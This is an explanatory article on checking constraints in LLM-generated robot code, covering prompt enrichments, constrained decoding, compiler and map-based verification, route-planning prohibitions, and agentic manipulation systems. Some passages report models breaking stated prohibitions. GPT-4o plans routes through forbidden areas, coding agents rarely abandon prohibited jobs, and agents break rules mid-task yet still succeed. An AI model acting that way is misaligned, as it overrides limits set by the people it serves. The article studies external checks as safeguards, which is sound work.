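The expert wrote the guidelines once, without tying them to a robot or behaviour. They are more general than the sentence about `pour`, but still specify what the model should change. The evidence covers only two behaviours on one robot, so it is too early to say how widely the guidelines apply.

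### Choosing an enrichment

These results suggest different remedies for different failures.

| What goes wrong | Remedy to try | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program has an invented or miscopied value | A lookup function | Someone has to keep the stored values correct |
| The model assembles a complicated movement badly | A ready-made function for the whole action | Development time and less flexibility |
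| The model misuses an unfamiliar function | A short usage example, with the parameters | The model may copy details that don't apply |
| The request leaves out a step or can mean two things | A sentence stating the step | Someone has to notice the gap |
| The model loses track of the robot's state | Comments that record the state after each action | Longer programs |
| The model falls back on a familiar way of structuring code | Written guidelines | An expert's time |

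Functions, examples and specific instructions work best together. A lookup function needs an example that shows how to call it, and a ready-made action may need a sentence to stop the model from performing part of the action itself. Chen and Huang's second prompt contained roughly this combination.

A function takes longer to develop than a sentence in the prompt, but every later program can use it. Fu and colleagues needed two to three weeks per task to write reliable programs for inserting a peg and passing an object between arms, and a dependable function for a similarly delicate action could take as long. That time would be well spent for a laboratory that pours samples every day. For a task the robot will do only once, it makes more sense to add the missing detail to the prompt, test the program in simulation and fix any errors.

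## Checking constraints outside the model

Examples, functions and specific instructions make correct code more likely, but a model can still break a rule in its prompt. Ordinary software can detect or prevent these violations. A script that compares every function call in a program with the permitted list gives the same result regardless of the prompt's length or the model's training. A model reviewing its own code is less dependable, because it can misjudge a rule during the review just as it did while writing the code.

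Software can intervene while the model is writing, before the program runs, or while the robot plans its route.

### While the model writes

In constrained decoding, a checker tests each token before it joins the program. The model proposes a token, and the checker works out whether any valid program could begin with the text so far plus that token. If none could, the system discards the token and tries another. Princis, Sharma and David (2026), in *TreeCoder*, write the resulting probabilities as

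$$P^{\Phi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \Phi(x_{1:t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\Phi$ is 1 if the text is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model writing a robot program has reached a function call. It gives a probability of 0.6 to `move_and_place_object`, which doesn't exist, 0.3 to `pour` and 0.1 to `close_gripper`. (Real names take several tokens, but the principle is the same.) If a checker blocks the undefined name, the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The program can no longer call an undefined function, but the checker has no information about which permitted function is right. The lines already written may also make sense only with the blocked function.

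This side effect can outweigh the benefit. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues tested a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with rules about what type of value each variable can hold. Six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters attempted short programming problems with and without the checker. They solved more problems without it in every setting, although the difference was not significant in two settings. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without the checker and 72.3% with it.

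The main reason is that the checker rejects some valid programs. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the checker doesn't support this. When Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints, 4,231 of its programs compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them (23%). In one problem, the natural solution calls a helper named `isPalindrome` before defining it. The checker blocked that name partway through, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number", so the finished program was valid but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

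A checker that accepts every valid program does better, mainly with weak models. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Enforcing the full grammar raised Gemma-2-2B's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that rarely made syntax errors, stayed at 62.5%. Models have learned to write a space before the equals sign, which is optional and doesn't affect a file's meaning. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid that space, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%.

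The results from *TreeCoder* seem to show the opposite. Its checks nearly doubled the share of Python problems that CodeLlama-7B, an old model, could solve. The table shows the effect of each check and how often the model broke the same rule when the rule was only in the prompt.

| Check | Problems solved | Rule broken with the prompt alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.3% | – |
| Valid syntax | 34.0% | 2.4% |
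| Correct function name and number of arguments | 36.1% | 1.9% |
| Valid types and syntax | 47.5% | 25.9% |
| Runs without errors | 47.1% | 39.6% |
| Passes the sample tests | 60.0% | 55.6% |

The largest gain comes from running the sample tests, which requires a finished program, so this is closer to writing several programs and keeping one that works than to blocking tokens. When Princis and colleagues had the model generate up to five whole programs, stopping when one passed the checks, it solved 57.6%. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since running the code adds a lot even when a model already writes valid code and grammar checks add little.

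*TreeCoder* also shows that enforcement can succeed where a prompt fails. Mistral-7B rarely followed an instruction to output only code and kept adding explanations. Princis and colleagues forced its answers to begin with `def`, which starts a Python function, and banned capital letters after the first line. The model then solved 33.7% of the problems. As they describe it, the ban would also block Python's `True` and `None`, so the checker would reject some valid programs.

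A list of permitted robot functions is much easier to enforce than a whole type system, because the checker only has to recognise the names on the list and any functions the program defines.

### Before the program runs

Python is difficult to check because it allows so many ways of writing the same thing. Two related systems from Sun Yat-sen University have the model write in a small robot language instead. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses commands such as `forward 2;`, which a compiler translates into Python. The compiler rejects unknown commands (`move 1.5;`), values of the wrong type (`forward table;`) and missing values (`goto 1;`). It sends the model a plain-language error message, and the model rewrites the program.

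GPT-4o wrote programs for 25 tasks. With no examples in the prompt, 12 programs compiled at first and 23 after repairs, but only 17 would have carried out the request. With one example per command, 24 compiled at the first attempt and 21 would have carried out the request. Repairs based on error messages therefore did not make up for the lack of examples showing the model how to use the commands.

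The guarantees in the title cover only the rules of the language, so if a user asks the robot to move back 3 metres and the model writes `backward 5;`, the program still compiles.

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that adds checks on the order of commands and on the robot's surroundings. VeBot requires the command `slam`, which starts mapping, to come before `goto`. It also requires the program to define each variable before using it and to keep values within range. A similar ordering rule would catch a pouring program that never starts its ROS node.

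VeBot then compares each movement with the robot's current map. It rejects `forward 3` if there is an obstacle 2 metres ahead, and `grasp "cup"` if the cup is out of reach. If a destination is in an unmapped area, the robot carries out the commands that have already passed, drives to the nearest reachable point on the map, updates the map and continues checking from there.

On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five models, from the small Qwen-8B to GPT-4o. Three methods in which the models wrote Python stayed below 60%. In 15 tasks on a real robot, GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time with VeBot and 53% with the best alternative. The comparison doesn't show how much of VeBot's advantage came from the checks, because its language is also simpler than Python. Nie and colleagues counted a task as a success if the code ran without errors or runtime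 failures within five repairs, so a robot that safely fetched the wrong bottle would have counted as succeeding.

### While the robot plans its route

A program may name only a destination and leave the route to planning software, so a ban on certain places has to apply to the route. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, do this with a system called STPR, which works in four steps:

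1. A person states the prohibition in words, such as keeping away from a hot fireplace, and gives any numbers it needs.
2. A language model writes a Python function that takes the coordinates of a point and returns `True` if the point is forbidden.
3. The system picks points throughout the forbidden region, normally 1,000 of them, and adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles.
4. An ordinary path planner looks for a route that keeps the robot clear of every obstacle, real or imaginary.

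In a simulated house, the robot had to stay out of a security camera's view, avoid a hidden hole, keep out of a kitchen with an animal in it, or keep a safe distance from a fireplace, depending on the scenario. With Llama-3.1-70B writing the functions, STPR met the constraint in all ten runs of each scenario. When GPT-4o planned the routes itself from an annotated picture of the house, it avoided the hole every time but failed every run of the other three scenarios.

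STPR correctly reported that no permitted route existed in the camera and kitchen scenarios, whereas GPT-4o drew a route anyway. This difference is useful because coding agents rarely abandon a prohibited job.

The planner's guarantee doesn't extend to the translation in the second step. The fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a safe limit of 50 and a "dissipation factor" of 0.5, but no formula. If the heat falls off exponentially, it reaches the limit about 6 metres away. If the factor scales an inverse-square law, the distance is about 3 metres:

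$$1000\,e^{-0.5d} = 50 \;\Rightarrow\; d \approx 6.0, \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 1000}{d^2} = 50 \;\Rightarrow\; d \approx 3.2.$$

The planner would respect either boundary perfectly. In the kitchen scenario, the model's function blocked only the area around the entrance, so it would fail in a kitchen with a second door. The smallest model Seffo and colleagues tried, Llama-3.1-1B, couldn't write a working function for any of the scenarios.

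The third step can also fail. With 100 points instead of 1,000, the planner produced invalid routes in the camera and fireplace scenarios, presumably because the imaginary obstacles had gaps between them.

### Three errors in the pouring task

Suppose a program for the 2023 pouring task contains three faults. It calls `move_and_place_object`, which doesn't exist. It gives the 500 mL beaker a radius of 0.065 m, but the prompt lists 5.5 cm. It also moves the gripper above the beaker before calling `pour`, although `pour` includes that movement. The table shows which checks would catch each fault.

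| Check | Undefined function | Wrong radius | Move above the beaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python's syntax check | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Comparison with the permitted functions | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Plausible range for a radius, such as 2 to 10 cm | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Comparison with a table of object sizes | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Test run with a collision check | Caught, if the program reaches the call | Missed | Missed, if the path is clear |
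| Ban on moving above the beaker before `pour` | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The collision check doesn't catch the wrong radius because the planner gets its sizes from the program. Here the error only adds a centimetre of clearance, so nothing looks wrong.

To catch the error, the checker needs the correct radius in a form it can read, along these lines:

```python
SIZES = {"beaker 500mL": {"radius": 0.055, "height": 0.12}}
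```

Once this table exists, the program might as well read sizes from it, as programs do with Chen and Huang's `get_object_dimensions`. A separate comparison is then useful only for numbers that the model still writes itself. The table also has to be right, because if the real beaker differs from its entry, the checker will reject a program that uses the correct size and accept one that uses the table's wrong size.

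The unneeded movement is harder to define. A checker could reject any move, before the call to `pour`, to a point $(x, y, z)$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{(x - x_b)^2 + (y - y_b)^2} < r \quad\text{and}\quad z > h,$$

where $(x_b, y_b)$ is the beaker's centre, $r$ is its radius and $h$ is the height of its rim. The program gets the beaker's position from the camera, so this check has to happen as the program runs, for example inside the function that moves the arm. If the checker takes $r$ from the program instead of the table, the forbidden zone will be a centimetre too wide on every side.

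Someone also has to think of the rule, and Chen and Huang did so only after seeing programs fail. A model could translate the prompt into checks automatically, but it might misread it. If the wording is ambiguous, the checker will enforce whichever reading the model chose.

Engineers can run the same checks on the prompt before giving it to a model. Checking the pouring prompt's worked example against the function list would have caught the unlisted `get_object_location`, and checking it against the sizes would have caught the mislabelled beaker.

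### Agents that inspect the results

The checks so far apply to a program the model has written, or is writing, in one go. In the strongest robot systems of late 2026, the model stays in control throughout the task. It runs a piece of code, then uses the result to choose its next step. Feedback helped older models in *CaP-X* and *RoboInspector*, and newer models use it much better.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, an Apple system that gives frontier models a Python session to read the cameras, measure objects and command the gripper's path. The software refuses motions that are too fast or out of reach, but leaves collision checks to the model. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 previewed its grasp of a banana and ran a collision check, which reported contact with both the banana and the table. The model accepted the contact with the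 banana and raised the gripper to avoid the table.

Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of episodes on a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 35.2% for the older Opus 4.5 using the same software. In 40% of its episodes, Opus 5.5 repaired a motion that the software had rejected. On real robot arms, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. One of those tasks was to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin. Opus 5.5 did this correctly in all nine trials, while two specialised robot-control models succeeded in three and two.

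These agents can measure sizes themselves, so they have less need to copy them from a prompt. In 66% of the simulated episodes, Opus 5.5 measured a container before putting something in it. That could prevent many errors like the invented dimensions seen in 2023. But measuring doesn't help with a rule such as "don't open the gripper until I confirm", which the model can learn only from the text.

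Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, tested how much it helps a model to see each result before deciding what to do next. One model wrote and revised a set of robot tools, such as a function that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The researchers then froze the tools, and other models used them on five simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 of 50 episodes when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one, but in only 12 of 50 when they inspected the scene and then wrote a complete program with the same tools. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

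Pouring is still difficult. Four models succeeded in only 7 of 20 attempts to pour liquid into a cup, even when choosing one tool at a time.

A bad check can also stop a capable agent. Like the TypeScript checker, the first version of the pick-and-place tool ruled out valid actions. It rejected every point on a shirt because it treated the shirt as a large rigid object. A model, guided by one of the researchers, revised the tool seven times before it could fold clothes.

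Bagherieh and colleagues found that ready-made routines for grasping and placing lowered the success of the four strongest models by up to 7.5 points but helped the weakest ones. The routines retried failed grasps internally and reported only whether they had succeeded, so the model had no information about what had gone wrong. Ge and colleagues found that tools helped all four of their models, but they compared these with models that had to choose one gripper position at a time, whereas the models in AMP1 could write code for a whole path. A function for a complete action is probably most useful to a strong model if it also reports why it failed.

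Some of the remaining failures involve constraints that were never in the prompt, so the agent had not forgotten them. On one set of tasks, AMP1 concluded that it had succeeded in almost all of the episodes it failed. The instructions didn't specify how far a drawer had to open or which side of a stove was the front, but the grading program applied its own standard. People who reviewed those episodes found that the agent had interpreted the instructions much as a person would. In a task based on mahjong, the agent had to stand a tile the right way up, which the instruction didn't mention. Its success rate rose from 10% to 100% after it practised and learned which attempts had passed.

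Graders can also reject correct results. In 34 of Opus 5.5's 206 failures on the main benchmark, an unreliable grader rejected a result that satisfied the instruction.

Neither study's main results count broken rules separately. In both, success depends mostly on the final state of the scene, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still succeed. For example, a real arm that hit the table could recover and finish the task. When the researchers ended a trial as soon as an error stopped the arm, AMP1's successes fell from 104 to 94. The tasks were also mostly short requests, with few standing prohibitions or facts in the prompt that a model could replace with its own. To find out how often agents break such rules, researchers would have to record every function call and check it against the prompt, including in successful episodes.
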